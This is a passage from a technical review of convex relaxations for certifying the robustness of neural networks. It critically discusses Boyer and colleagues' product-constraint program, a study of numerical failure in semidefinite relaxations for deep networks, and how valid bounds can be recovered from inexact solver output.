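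The objective now contains the products $\beta_js_j$, which we bound with product constraints. If $s_j$ lies between $L_j$ and $U_j$, multiplying the bounds on $\beta_j$ and $s_j$ gives four inequalities, such as $\beta_j(U_j-s_j)\ge 0$ and $(1-\beta_j)(s_j-L_j)\ge 0$. Since only one $\beta_j$ can be 1, the product of any two different $\beta_j$ is zero.

To make the program smaller, Boyer and colleagues also replace every always-active neuron with its linear formula, except in the last hidden layer. This creates products between distant layers, which the layer-based matrices do not contain. They replace those products with linear upper and lower bounds, so the ReLU equations become weaker inequalities.

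They compared their program with two earlier relaxations on two classifiers of handwritten digits, 9×100 and 9×200, and a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs with 100 classes. The allowed pixel changes were 0.026, 0.015 and 0.001, respectively. The entries are the number of correctly classified images that each method certified and the average time per image for all classes together:

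| Network | Layer-based, triangle cuts | The same with 10% of the products | One program for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| 9×200 | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| CIFAR-100 | one image only, 72,136 s | one image only, 92,776 s | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

The new method's advantage is clearest when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it took 35 minutes on average, while the earlier methods need 99 programs per image and took at least 20 hours for the single image tested. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

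The results are less informative about the value of products. Boyer and colleagues write that products improve the certification rate, but adding 10% of them to the layer-based relaxation certified no more images and took about 7 and 13 times as long. Their own program certified 15 more images than the earlier methods on 9×200, where it used 60% of the products, but 16 fewer on 9×100, where it used all of them. The weaker ReLU inequalities probably explain at least part of the loss on 9×100, because substituting them reduced the number of certificates in a separate test of ten images on that network. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the products from that of the other changes.

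Boyer and colleagues suggest using their program inside branch-and-bound. Each branch fixes more neurons, so the substitution would shrink the programs more at deeper nodes of the tree.

### Numerical failure in deep networks

Adding constraints can also make a program harder to solve accurately. Interior-point solvers work best when some positive definite matrix satisfies all the constraints. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* tested how far inside the feasible set such a matrix can be by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of the relaxed matrix in 512-bit arithmetic. The networks had 20 neurons per layer and were trained on digit images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels.

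| Layers | Average largest possible smallest eigenvalue | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.1\cdot10^{-5}$ | 98% |
| 4 | $1.7\cdot10^{-6}$ | 98% |
| 6 | $8.1\cdot10^{-8}$ | 98% |
| 8 | $3.5\cdot10^{-9}$ | 98% |
| 10 | $-4.1\cdot10^{-10}$ | 18% |
| 16 | $-1.2\cdot10^{-9}$ | 0% |

The researchers conclude that strict feasibility disappears at about ten layers, but the eigenvalue may instead stay positive and keep shrinking. Up to eight layers, it falls by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers, so we would expect about $10^{-10}$ at ten layers. The small negative values there are numerical errors of a similar size, so the experiment cannot distinguish a tiny positive eigenvalue from zero.

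Their theoretical explanation is also incomplete. If a neuron's computed upper bound is 0, its row in the matrix must be zero, so no feasible matrix is positive definite. But preprocessing removes every such neuron. An inactive neuron that preprocessing misses has a positive computed bound, which does not force its row to be zero.

Either way, the best S-procedure bound still equals the Shor value, because the multiplier problem for a ReLU network on a box is always strictly feasible. The difficulty is numerical, since the best multipliers may be extremely large, or no finite multipliers may attain the bound, and the solver may stop without a usable answer. In a second experiment, with full-size digit images and ordinary precision, the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues succeeded on 98% of the problems with eight layers, 14% with ten and none with twelve. The layer-based relaxation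 with triangle cuts succeeded on 82%, 2% and none at the same depths.

Of the five remedies tested, removing the activation bounds from the hidden layers worked best. It made all problems with up to twelve layers solvable, along with 66% of those with sixteen. Allowing a small error in each ReLU equation solved 78% at twelve layers and 24% at sixteen, but loosened the bounds more. The researchers call the activation bounds harmful and report that removing them reduced accuracy only slightly.

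This advice conflicts with the results of Raghunathan and colleagues, whose certificates became almost useless without activation bounds. The accuracy comparison included only problems that every method could solve, which excludes nearly all the networks with ten or more layers, where activation bounds should matter most. In the chain of ten ReLUs on $[-7,1]$, for example, a single activation bound after the first neuron lowers the certified bound from 3.53 to 1. Removing activation bounds may therefore make a deep problem solvable but leave a certified bound too weak to be useful.

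An inaccurate solution can still yield a valid certificate. Suppose the solver returns nonnegative multipliers for the inequalities and a bound $d$, but the remainder matrix's smallest eigenvalue is $-\varepsilon$ instead of 0. If interval arithmetic shows that $\|v\|^2+1\le R$ for every signal of the network, the remainder is at least $-\varepsilon R$ on those signals, so $d+\varepsilon R$ is a valid bound. With 1,000 variables between −10 and 10 and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, the correction is about 0.0001.
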